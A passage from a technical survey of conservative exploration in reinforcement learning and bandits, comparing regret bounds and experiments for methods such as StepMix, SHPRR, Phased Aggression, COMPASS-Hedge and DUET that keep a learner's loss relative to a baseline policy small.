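ignoring logarithms. The first term is the best possible without a constraint, and the other terms do not grow with K. To get this, Li and colleagues needed tight certificates for policies that depend on past data. They compare each candidate with a fixed policy that follows the baseline for the same number of steps and acts optimally afterwards. The certificates follow the policy that actually runs, so they could probably also supply LCBCE with what the appendix of Yang and colleagues lacked for tabular problems.

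Li and colleagues consider their added regret to match the lower bound of Yang and colleagues up to a small constant, although their rule is stricter. The lower bound has 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) where theirs has 1/κ², which is larger by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/κ. This factor is 3 for the margin and gap of the five-armed bandit and 11 if the best arm earns 1. Their comparison also leaves out the term S/κ, which can be the largest. In the earlier problem with 12 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, where the baseline earns 5, the gap is 1 and κ is 0.5, the terms with Δ₀ add up to about 1.34 million, compared with 64,000 for the corresponding bound under the cumulative constraint. These figures don't establish whether the stricter rule really adds more regret, because the lower bound comes from the weaker rule.

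General methods for constrained Markov decision processes can also enforce a minimum value per episode. In the regret bounds of two such algorithms, OptPess-LP and DOPE, the safety requirement multiplies the leading term instead of adding to it. For the same problem, DOPE's leading term is about 220 times that of StepMix.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithms on small random problems with five states, five actions and three steps. StepMix and EpsMix followed the baseline at first and then converged to the best policy, with no violations in ten runs per setting. EpsMix was slightly faster. An unconstrained learner, BPI-UCBVI, violated the constraint in early episodes. In an even smaller problem, DOPE was the first to leave the baseline but had much higher regret than StepMix, and OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

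### A baseline learned from old records

A hospital may have records of past treatments but no written policy that a computer could follow. In this case, Li and colleagues extract a policy from the records with VI-LCB and give it to StepMix as the baseline. VI-LCB is an offline method that chooses the policy with the best pessimistic estimate.

The extracted policy may be somewhat worse than the doctors' own. The theorem reserves half of the safety margin for this error, so the new margin κ̄ is half the amount by which the doctors' policy exceeds γ. The records must contain on the order of

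H⁵SA / κ̄²

episodes. The regret bound keeps its form, with κ̄ in place of κ and a gap that is larger by κ̄. In the problem with 12 states, the terms with the gap roughly triple, to 3.8 million, and the formula asks for 77 million recorded episodes.

The experiments needed far fewer recorded episodes than the formula requires. They had five states, five actions and three steps, with a threshold of 2.2, and no policy could earn more than 3. Even a perfect policy in the records would give a margin κ̄ of only 0.4, for which the formula gives about 38,000 episodes, ignoring constant factors. Li and colleagues used 5,000 and 8,000, and StepMix and EpsMix performed nearly as well as when they were given a baseline. More records gave a better starting policy and faster learning.

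The theorem still requires the doctors' policy to be safe, because a policy that falls below γ leaves no margin to divide.

### Limiting the loss within one episode

*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu, Ma and colleagues, limits the total loss in each patient's episode to at most an allowance η, whereas a rule on a policy's value limits only the average over possible episodes. The loss at each step is how much worse the chosen action is than continuing with the baseline from the patient's current state. An action that is better than the baseline counts as zero loss, so a good choice at the first visit cannot offset a bad one at the second.

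The algorithm also computes a new baseline after each episode, using pessimistic estimates from all the data. Once the data show that a treatment works, the learner has to use it or something nearly as good. At the start, however, there are no data, so the rule may compare the learner with a poor baseline.

The algorithm follows a UCB-VI policy and keeps an upper estimate of the loss so far. When this estimate exceeds η/2, it overrides the policy's actions with the baseline's for the rest of the episode. The other half of the allowance covers the last exploratory action, because Xu and colleagues assume that no single action, in any state, can lose more than η/2. This assumption also allows the learner to start, since it may try one unknown action on the first patient. For a drug that could kill with a single dose, the assumption fails unless the allowance is so large that it offers no real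 protection.

Xu and colleagues also explore the later states, by continuing an interrupted exploration with another patient. Suppose the allowance runs out at the third visit, when the patient has a mild fever. The algorithm treats the next patients according to the baseline until one of them has a mild fever too, then resumes the UCB-VI policy. Once it has collected ten exploratory steps, it joins them into one artificial episode of ten visits and gives that to UCB-VI.

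The base learner is thus a nearly ordinary algorithm trained on nearly ordinary data. The joined episode would match a real one exactly only if the policy counted steps within the joined episode. The printed rule instead uses the current patient's step number, which can differ from that count if the second patient develops the fever at the sixth visit.

The method works only if every policy eventually visits every state, in at most half an episode on average. Otherwise, the algorithm might wait forever for a patient in the right condition. The regret after N episodes is then at most

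20HL√(SAHN) + 250H²S²AL² + (960H³S/η) · √(2ALHN)

where L is a logarithm. The first two terms are the regret of UCB-VI, and the last is the price of the rule. Unlike the added regret of StepMix, it grows with the square root of N. Xu and colleagues call this price negligible because it multiplies the ordinary regret only by a constant. But with 12 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, η = 1 and a million episodes, the last term is about 3,800 times the first. The shorter form in which they state the bound also has √S where this term has S, and it omits η.

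In tests on a model of sepsis treatment built from the MIMIC-III hospital data, the algorithm's regret fell about as fast as that of UCB-VI and the cumulative method CUCB-VI, and came closer to theirs as the allowance grew. It stayed within the allowance most of the time, while the other two exceeded it much more often. CUCB-VI does not aim to meet this rule, so the comparison mainly shows how little the cumulative constraint protects individual patients.

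A second test simulated HIV treatment, where the patient's state varies continuously. Deep networks replaced the estimates, and the algorithm resumed exploration when a patient's state was close enough to the recorded one. The table gives the best discounted return over 1,000 episodes, in millions.

| Algorithm | Best return |
|---|---|
| Override, allowance 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Override, allowance 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
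| Override, allowance 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The override greatly reduced violations compared with ordinary Q-learning. Xu and colleagues also conclude that it earns more than conservative Q-learning, which always acts on pessimistic estimates. The differences are small, though, and the middle allowance did worse than conservative Q-learning and the allowances on either side of it. This version has no proof, because nobody knows whether the networks' estimates are valid bounds.

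### Certificates by importance sampling

Daoudi and colleagues obtain valid bounds without a model of the environment. Their constraint is cumulative, but a per-episode constraint needs such bounds even more, because the learner must verify that a policy is good enough before running it.

Importance sampling is the reweighting of logged data described in the previous section. The probabilities of the patient's reactions cancel out of the weights, so the learner needs to know only how likely each policy was to choose the recorded actions. Daoudi and colleagues control the weights by dividing by the episode's average likelihood under all policies run so far, and by cutting off any weight above a limit. Dividing by the average would reduce the weight of 1,024 in the earlier example to below 10 if a tenth of the log came from the new policy.

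Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, proposes the policy with the highest upper bound and tests it in much the same way as LCBCE. After k episodes, the width of the bounds is of order k^(−ε/(1+ε)), where ε is between 0 and 1 and depends on how extreme the weights can be. At best, ε is 1 and the width shrinks like 1/√k. The added regret is then of order

Δ₀v² / (αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀))

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, where v measures how much the policies differ. This is the formula of Yang and colleagues with v in place of C. For smaller ε, the base learner's regret grows like n^(1/(1+ε)) instead of √n. Repeating their calculation with that exponent turns C²/(αV₀ + Δ₀) into

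C^(1+1/ε) / (αV₀ + Δ₀)^(1/ε)

which is also the form of COPTIMIST's bound. At ε = 1/2, the regret constant enters with its third power, so a base learner that learns more slowly needs a much larger budget.

The theorem requires v to be finite for every policy the learner may choose, so the learner cannot choose a policy that takes an action the logged policies never take.

The learner could use the same certificates under an episode-wise rule by testing only the next policy. At first, all the data would come from the baseline, so only policies close to it could pass. If an episode has ten actions and the new policy is at most 5% more likely than the baseline to take each one, no episode has a weight above 1.63, and a moderate number of records may be enough. The learner would again have to move away from the baseline in small steps.

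### Finding the best option with a limited loss

Some operators want to experiment for a while, pick a policy and stop. For StepMix, the number of episodes this takes can be derived from the regret bound by the same conversion as for LCBCE. A policy picked at random from the run is, on average, within ε of the best after roughly H³SA/ε² episodes (the leading term) plus the constraint's added regret divided by ε. In the problem with 12 states and ε = 0.1, the leading term is 4.8 million episodes, and the constraint adds about 13 million. At ε = 0.01, the leading term is 480 million and the constraint adds 134 million, so the constraint accounts for a smaller share of the episodes as ε shrinks, as it does under the cumulative constraint.

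Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, study a related bandit problem in which the learner has at most T trials to find the best of K arms. Its total reward may never fall more than B, a limit fixed from the start, below what the baseline would have earned. The limit applies to the rewards received, and good arms can refill the budget. The learner knows the baseline's average reward but cannot play the baseline, so it has no safe way to build up the budget.

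This limits the total, so a single trial may still yield no reward. It can also be used under the cumulative conservative constraint. If the baseline's reward is constant, an operator can play it until the savings reach B, then run the experiment, which may use them up. If each baseline round saves 0.05, saving the 384 that Nouli and colleagues allow in their main simulations would take 7,680 rounds.

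Their algorithm builds on sequential halving, which tries all remaining arms equally often, drops the worse half and repeats until one arm is left. Because it drops bad arms early, later trials lose less. In the five-armed bandit, the four arms other than the baseline earn 0.45 on average, 0.05 less than the baseline. Once the learner has dropped two of the 0.4 arms, the remaining two average 0.5, the same as the baseline, so trying them further loses nothing on average.

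SH-RR, an existing method for limited resources, also uses sequential halving, but its theory requires that resource consumption is never negative. One can meet this requirement by counting losses relative to the baseline and ignoring gains, which is safe but wasteful. For example, suppose the baseline pays 0.5 and the best arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The arm gains 0.1 per trial on average over the baseline, but it appears to lose 0.2 when gains are ignored.

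SHPRR also counts gains and gives more of the budget to the early phases. Each phase gets a share proportional to the number of remaining arms raised to a power between 0 and 1. With eight arms and a budget of 100, a power of 0 gives each of the three phases 33, while a power of 1 gives them 57, 29 and 14, the same amount per remaining arm. Any unused budget or gain carries over to the next phase. A single trial can lose at most 1, so each phase ends when less than 1 of its budget remains, and the total loss can never exceed B.

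The probability of choosing a wrong arm is at most

7 · log₂(K)² · exp(−Γ / (8 · log₂(K)²))

Here Γ is the smallest value, over all phases, of the guaranteed number of trials per arm times the square of a gap between arms. In a phase with n arms and a budget share b, each arm is guaranteed the smaller of T/(n · log₂ K) and b/(6nD) trials, where D is the gap of an arm that ranks about 2n-th. The first limit comes from the number of trials and the second from the permitted loss. If the second limit is larger in every phase, the permitted loss does not affect the bound.

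Even then, the exponent is smaller by a factor of about log₂(K)², or 9 with eight arms, than in the bound Nouli and colleagues prove for resources with fixed costs, a setting that includes ordinary sequential halving. In addition, the theorem covers a version that judges arms only by the current phase's data, while the experiments use all data so far. They have no matching lower bound, because the usual proofs do not work when the budget can refill.

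The experiments used 500 simulations for each setting, with up to 50,000 trials and a baseline near the top 3% of arms. In a setting called Trap, SHPRR with a power of 0.9 found the best arm in 93% of runs, compared with 53% for SH-RR and 46% for AT-LUCB, a method based on confidence bounds. When one arm stood out and all others were equally bad, AT-LUCB succeeded in 99.8% of runs and SHPRR in about 90%. Dropping arms early helps little in that case because the remaining bad arms are no better than the dropped ones.

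Nouli and colleagues also used votes from three *New Yorker* caption contests, each with 3,000 to 6,000 captions as arms. The captions at the top 1% mark were the baseline. A power of 0.5 worked best in two contests, with success rates of 53% and 72%, and 0.9 worked best in the third. They recommend 0.5 when the operator knows little about the arms.

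## Adversarial environments and guarantees that do not grow with time

The conservative constraint permits a loss that grows with time. In the five-armed bandit with α = 0.1, the learner may be 500 behind the baseline after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 behind after a million. An additive baseline guarantee limits the total loss to a constant, or to an amount that grows logarithmically. Nouli and colleagues set such a limit for an experiment with a fixed number of trials. Other researchers want this kind of limit for a learner that keeps running, has low regret compared with the best arm, and may face an adversary who chooses the rewards.

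### Why the fractional wrapper falls short

Suppose an operator wants to lose at most b over T rounds and tries to get this from a fractional constraint. The permitted loss per round, αV₀, then has to be b/T. The regret that the constraint adds is of order

C²Δ₀ / (αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀))

which becomes about C²T/b when b/T is much smaller than the gap. For a fixed b this grows in proportion to T, and if b grows like log T, it still grows like T/log T.

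With C = 4, a gap of 0.1 and b = 50, Budget-Exploration needs about 7,600 baseline rounds for a horizon of 10,000 and about 800,000 for a horizon of one million. The wrapper is slow because it spreads the allowance evenly, saving only b/T per baseline round. If the whole 50 were available at the start, the base learner would need no baseline rounds, because its shortfall against the baseline, at most 4√n − 0.1n after n rounds, never exceeds 40. With a gap of 0.01, however, the base learner could fall 400 behind, and an adversary can keep the gap at zero for any number of rounds.

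For a bandit, C² is roughly the number of arms K, so the added regret is roughly KT/b. Lattimore's lower bound for algorithms whose regret against one arm is at most b has the same form, so a different wrapper would not reduce the added regret much. To do better, the learner needs more information or a baseline that is not a single arm.

### Phased Aggression: full information

With full information, the learner divides its weight among the arms each round, earns the weighted average of their rewards, and then sees what every arm would have earned, as an investor sees the returns of all stocks. In *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) studied learners meant to do well against both the best arm and a fixed mixture, such as the average of all arms.

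Ordinary algorithms can fail the second test even when all arms are equally good. The 2007 conference version of *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* gives an example in which two arms take turns paying 1 over T rounds. After the first arm pays, the learner moves about 1/√T of its weight to that arm, just before the second arm's turn. With 10,000 rounds, this shift is 0.01, so the learner earns 0.99 instead of 1 in every two rounds and ends up 50 behind the average of the two arms. In general, it falls behind by an amount of order √T.

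Their algorithm, Phased Aggression, mixes a base learner with the baseline. It uses a limit R on the base learner's regret over the whole horizon:

1. The base learner starts with a weight of w = 1/R, and the baseline gets the rest.
2. The algorithm tracks how far the baseline has fallen behind the best arm since the last restart.
3. If the baseline is more than 2R behind, the algorithm doubles w, up to a maximum of 1, and restarts the base learner.

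During a phase, the base learner can fall at most R behind the baseline, so the mixture falls at most wR behind it. When a phase ends, the baseline is 2R behind the best arm and the base learner is at most R behind that arm. The base learner has therefore earned at least R more than the baseline, and the mixture has earned at least wR more. The table shows this for R = 400.

| Phase | Weight on the base learner | Largest possible loss to the baseline | Gains from earlier phases, at least |
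|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 256 | 255 |
| 10 | 1 | 400 | 511 |

The possible loss never exceeds the earlier gains by more than 1, so the total loss relative to the baseline is at most 1. The learner can take larger risks only after it has beaten the baseline, because playing the baseline here does not increase the loss it can risk.

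In exchange, the regret compared with the best arm is higher, because each phase can add about 2R. In this example the bound is about 7,600 instead of 400, and in general it is of order √(T log N) · (log T + log log N) for N arms. Some increase is unavoidable, since any algorithm with regret of order √T compared with the best arm must, in the worst case, lose order √T compared with the average. Even if the regret is allowed to reach √(T log T)/10, the worst-case loss compared with the average must still grow like a small power of T.

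### Coverage: learning from baseline rounds

Under bandit feedback the learner sees only the reward of the arm it played. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, get around Lattimore's lower bound by requiring a baseline that chooses at random and plays every arm with probability at least q. This property is called coverage. (The paper writes δ for q.)

Coverage makes baseline rounds informative. The usual loss estimates divide by the probability of playing the arm. They stay moderate as long as the baseline keeps a fixed share of the weight, because then no probability gets close to zero. Müller and colleagues run Phased Aggression on these estimates. The algorithm's expected loss exceeds the baseline's by at most 1, and its expected regret against the best arm is of order √T/q, up to logarithmic factors. It needs to know the horizon and q.

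*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, the preprint from October 2026, proves that coverage is necessary. In its Proposition C.1, the baseline always plays an arm with a constant loss of 1/2, and a second arm is either better or worse by ε on average. Let B be the larger of 1 and the most the algorithm loses to the baseline when the second arm is worse. The proof sets ε = 1/(22B).

If the second arm is worse, each trial loses ε, so the algorithm can afford at most B/ε = 22B² trials on average. Telling the two cases apart takes a number of trials of order 1/ε² = 484B². So when the second arm is in fact better, there is a chance of more than 13% that the algorithm plays it in at most half of the rounds. Unless B is at least √T/30, its regret is then at least

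T / (330B)

If B grows like log T, the regret is of order T/log T, the same rate as with the fractional wrapper. With B = 1 + log T, the bound is about 200 after a million rounds, which is less than √T, but about 140,000 after a billion rounds, which is more than four times √T.

A company can create coverage, but this lowers its reward. Suppose Zonlex shows its existing page to 80% of visitors and each of the four alternatives to 5%. In the five-armed bandit, this mixture earns 0.49 per round instead of 0.5, so it loses 100 over 10,000 rounds before any learning algorithm starts. The additive guarantee holds relative to the mixture, but the loss relative to the old page keeps growing with time.

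Low coverage also makes the algorithm very slow. For five arms, q = 0.05 and a million rounds, the algorithm of Müller and colleagues sets R to about 35,900. The mixture earns 0.11 less per round than the best arm, so it takes about 650,000 rounds to fall 2R behind. Until then, the base learner has a weight of 1/35,900. Müller and colleagues show that regret must grow at least like √(T/q), so a better algorithm might reduce the factor from 1/q to 1/√q, which for q = 0.05 is a reduction from 20 to about 4.5. They give a separate algorithm that achieves this for random rewards.

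Coverage comes more naturally in games. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy plays each move with probability 1/3 and breaks even on average against any opponent, even a weak one. With this strategy as the baseline, a player risks an expected loss of at most 1 and can still win an amount proportional to T from an opponent who keeps making the same mistakes.

Müller and colleagues tested this in three-card Kuhn poker, over 1,000 rounds and five repetitions. The minimax strategy never uses some actions, so they restricted the learner to the others, which gave a coverage of 1/3. One opponent played well except that it always bet with the lowest card. Minimax play won nothing from this opponent, and an ordinary learner lost money before it started winning. The protected learner played like minimax at first and then won at about the same rate as the ordinary learner, without the early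 losses. In longer games, coverage refers to whole sequences of a player's own actions, so with ten decisions between two actions each, it can be at most 1/1,024.

### Learning without a known horizon

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) returns to full information and removes the need to know the horizon. Its algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, wraps Hedge, which gives more weight to arms with lower past losses. COMPASS-Hedge replaces the fixed limit R with an estimate that starts at 2. When Hedge's regret exceeds the estimate, COMPASS-Hedge doubles the estimate until the regret no longer exceeds it, then restarts with a small weight on Hedge.

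The estimate also adapts to the environment. Against an adversary, Hedge's regret over T rounds with A arms is of order √(T log A), or about 1,270 for a million rounds and five arms. When rewards are random and the gap between the best two arms is 0.1, the regret is of order (log A)/0.1, or about 16 for five arms. In that case the estimate can stay small, so the algorithm needs less evidence to move away from a poor baseline.

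Hu and colleagues prove that the expected loss relative to the baseline is of order log²T. The regret relative to the best arm is of order √(T log A) · log²T against an adversary and log A · log²T/Δ with random rewards, where Δ is the gap between the best two arms. The bound for random rewards requires a single best arm. If two arms are tied for best, the one with the better record keeps changing by chance, and the proof fails.

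The adversarial result assumes that the environment reacts only weakly to the learner. Over any T rounds, the total effect of past play on the average losses must be at most of order √T. An opponent who changes the average losses by 0.1 every round in response to the learner's last move would violate this assumption.

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues ran COMPASS-Hedge and two versions of Hedge on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. COMPASS-Hedge had much lower regret than the other two, whether measured against NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight, or against an index fund. The two results are not independent, because the regrets differ by the amount that NVIDIA beat the index fund. That amount is the same for every algorithm, so both comparisons must rank the algorithms in the same order.

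### DUET

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, by the same three researchers, extends the method to bandit feedback and to actions that combine several arms. Its algorithm, DUET, is for problems such as choosing a route made up of several road segments and seeing the delay on each segment used, which is a combinatorial semi-bandit.

Coverage is easier here because the baseline only has to use every arm with probability at least q, not every combination of arms. For example, a baseline that plays {1, 2} half the time and {2, 3} otherwise covers all three arms, so the learner can estimate the loss of {1, 3} even though the baseline never plays it.

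In each round, DUET follows the base learner's distribution with weight w and the baseline's with weight 1 − w. Let L be the largest possible loss of an action in one round. DUET starts with a threshold of R = 2L and a weight of w = L/R = 1/2. After each round it calculates two numbers from the estimated losses since the last restart: how far the base learner is behind the best fixed action, and how far the baseline is behind the same action. Two tests follow:

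1. If the base learner is more than R behind, DUET doubles R, resets w to L/R and starts a fresh base learner.
2. Otherwise, if the baseline is more than 4R behind and w is below 1, DUET doubles w and starts a fresh base learner.

Suppose L = 1 and R = 8, so w starts at 1/8. If the second test ends the phase, the baseline is more than 32 behind and the base learner is at most 8 behind, so the base learner is more than 24 ahead of the baseline and the mixture is more than 3 ahead. In the next phase, w is 1/4. The base learner can fall at most 2R = 16 behind, because the round that triggers the first test can overshoot the threshold by up to R. The mixture then loses at most 4 in this phase, and at most 1 over the two phases together.

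The same calculation shows that the estimated loss for each value of R is at most 2L, however many times w doubles. The order of the tests matters because a phase counts as a gain only if the base learner's regret is still below the threshold. R can double only a logarithmic number of times, which leads to the first of DUET's three guarantees.

| Guarantee | Extra conditions | Order for a fixed set of actions |
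|---|---|---|
| Loss relative to the baseline | none | log T |
| Regret against an adversary | none | √(T/q) · log³T |
| Regret with random losses | independent rounds, one best action | log⁴T/(qΔ) |

All three require coverage and an adversary that cannot predict the learner's random draw, though the adversary may know all past rounds and the current probabilities. They do not require Hu and colleagues' limit on the adversary's reactions. DUET does not need the horizon, the gap Δ or the type of environment as inputs.

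The regret guarantees are harder to prove than the first guarantee because the data decide when a phase ends. A lucky run of estimates can make an action look best and end the phase at that moment, so an ordinary regret bound for one fixed action and a fixed number of rounds is not enough. While the baseline has weight, coverage limits this effect. Once w reaches 1, DUET switches to a different base learner, whose regret bound never decreases from round to round. The value of that bound at the end of a longer run of fixed length therefore also bounds the regret of a phase that ends early.

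For the covering baseline in the five-armed bandit, the expected loss is at most 44 after 10,000 rounds and 58 after a million. The regret bounds are far less informative at these horizons. Even if the unspecified constant in the adversarial bound is 1, the bound stays above a loss of 1 per round for about 640 billion rounds. DUET also has to list every possible action as long as the baseline has any weight, which is impractical for a large road network.

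### On average or in every round

An additive guarantee allows a smaller loss than a fractional one over a long run, but most additive guarantees hold only on average.

| Method | Permitted loss | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB, CLUCB, LCBCE | a fraction α | in all rounds at once, with probability 1 − δ |
| Safe-playing strategy, GenCB | a fraction α of received reward | in all rounds, with certainty |
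| Müller and colleagues | 1 | on average over runs, at the known horizon |
| Hu and colleagues | order log²T | on average over runs, at any fixed T |
| DUET | order log T | on average over runs, at any fixed T |

An expected loss of 44 still allows a loss of 4,400 in one run out of 100. A guarantee on expected loss also does not cover a manager who stops the algorithm when it is furthest behind, since that moment depends on the data. DUET's accounting holds in every run, but only for estimated losses. When the mixture plays an arm that had probability 0.025, the estimate multiplies that arm's loss by 40, so in a single run the estimates can be far from the true losses.

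DUET could also meet the fractional constraint on average. In the running example, about 560 rounds of the covering baseline save enough to cover DUET's limit on the expected loss at every later round. Budget-Exploration needs a similar number of rounds, 534, but DUET does not need to know the gap or a regret constant. However, DUET does not give the high-probability guarantee of the conservative algorithms.

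### Hard constraints with adversarial losses

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, October 2026) studies a problem in which a guarantee for every episode is possible despite an adversary. The adversary changes the losses from episode to episode, but the constraint applies to separate costs, such as fuel use. The cost distribution and the transition probabilities are fixed, so past data can certify a policy's costs, though not its future losses.

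The operator supplies a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the cap by a margin κ. An earlier algorithm by Stradi and others, S-OPS, proposes a policy that might have low loss and calculates a pessimistic estimate of its cost. If this exceeds the cap, S-OPS runs the baseline for the whole episode with probability

(estimated cost − cap) / (estimated cost − baseline cost)

and the proposed policy otherwise. If the cap is 2.0, the baseline costs 1.6 and the estimate is 3.6, the baseline runs in 80% of episodes, and the expected cost is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 2.0. As with EpsMix, the guarantee averages over the coin toss, and an episode with the new policy may exceed the cap.

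The original analysis gave a regret of order √T/κ² for κ below 1. Zuo and Stradi reduce this to √T/κ without changing the mixing rule. Under this rule, the probability of running the baseline is at most the product of 1/κ, the proposed policy's estimated excess cost, and the probability that the proposed policy runs. The original proof left out the last factor, which matters because a policy that runs often also produces data that reduce the uncertainty in its estimated excess cost.

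Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a safer baseline. Let κ* be the largest margin that any policy can achieve. MA-OPS finds a policy with a margin of at least κ*/2 in about 1/(κκ*) episodes, meets the constraints throughout the search, and then gives this policy to S-OPS as the baseline. Its regret is of order

√T/κ* + 1/(κκ*)

ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem. With κ = 0.1, κ* = 1 and a million episodes, this is about 1,010, compared with 10,000 for S-OPS. Zuo and Stradi prove a lower bound with the same dependence on T, κ and κ*.

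The original baseline meets the constraints, so the regret bound also limits how much more the learner loses than that baseline. This limit grows like √T, so it is not an additive baseline guarantee. The method also would not work if the cap applied to the adversarial losses themselves, since a policy with low losses in all earlier episodes could have high losses in the next.

### The squared cost from 2016

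Wu and colleagues left open whether, against an adversary, the constraint must add regret of order K/(αμ₀)² rather than K/(αμ₀), as it does for random rewards. Müller and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* do not answer this question, because they use a different constraint and their guarantees hold only on average.

The square may reflect how the safe-playing strategy actually performs, not just a weakness of the proof. The strategy's test depends only on past rewards, so an adversary who sees those rewards knows in advance when the strategy will play the baseline. The adversary can give another arm a reward of 1 in exactly those rounds and slightly less than the baseline's reward in the others. The strategy then loses 1 − μ₀ in each baseline round and gets no data about the other arm. There can be about K/(αμ₀)² such rounds if the base learner's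 losses come close to its regret bound. This argument does not apply if the adversary has to fix all rewards in advance, and a wrapper that decides at random when to play the baseline might avoid the problem.

Wu and colleagues mention that Lattimore's Exp3-γ has much lower regret against an adversary but does not satisfy the constraint in every round. DUET offers another trade-off. If the operator uses half of the permitted loss to try random arms, each of the K arms has a coverage of αμ₀/(2K), and DUET's regret is of order √(KT/(αμ₀)). Ignoring logarithms, this is below K/(αμ₀)² for short horizons, but with the logarithms included, the bound is vacuous at those horizons.

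Zuo and Stradi's lower bound contains 1/(κκ*), which becomes 1/κ² if no policy is safer than the baseline. But they also list a lower bound with 1/κ² for bandits with random losses and a constraint in every round. The square comes from this stricter constraint, not from the adversary, so it does not settle the question for the cumulative constraint of 2016.
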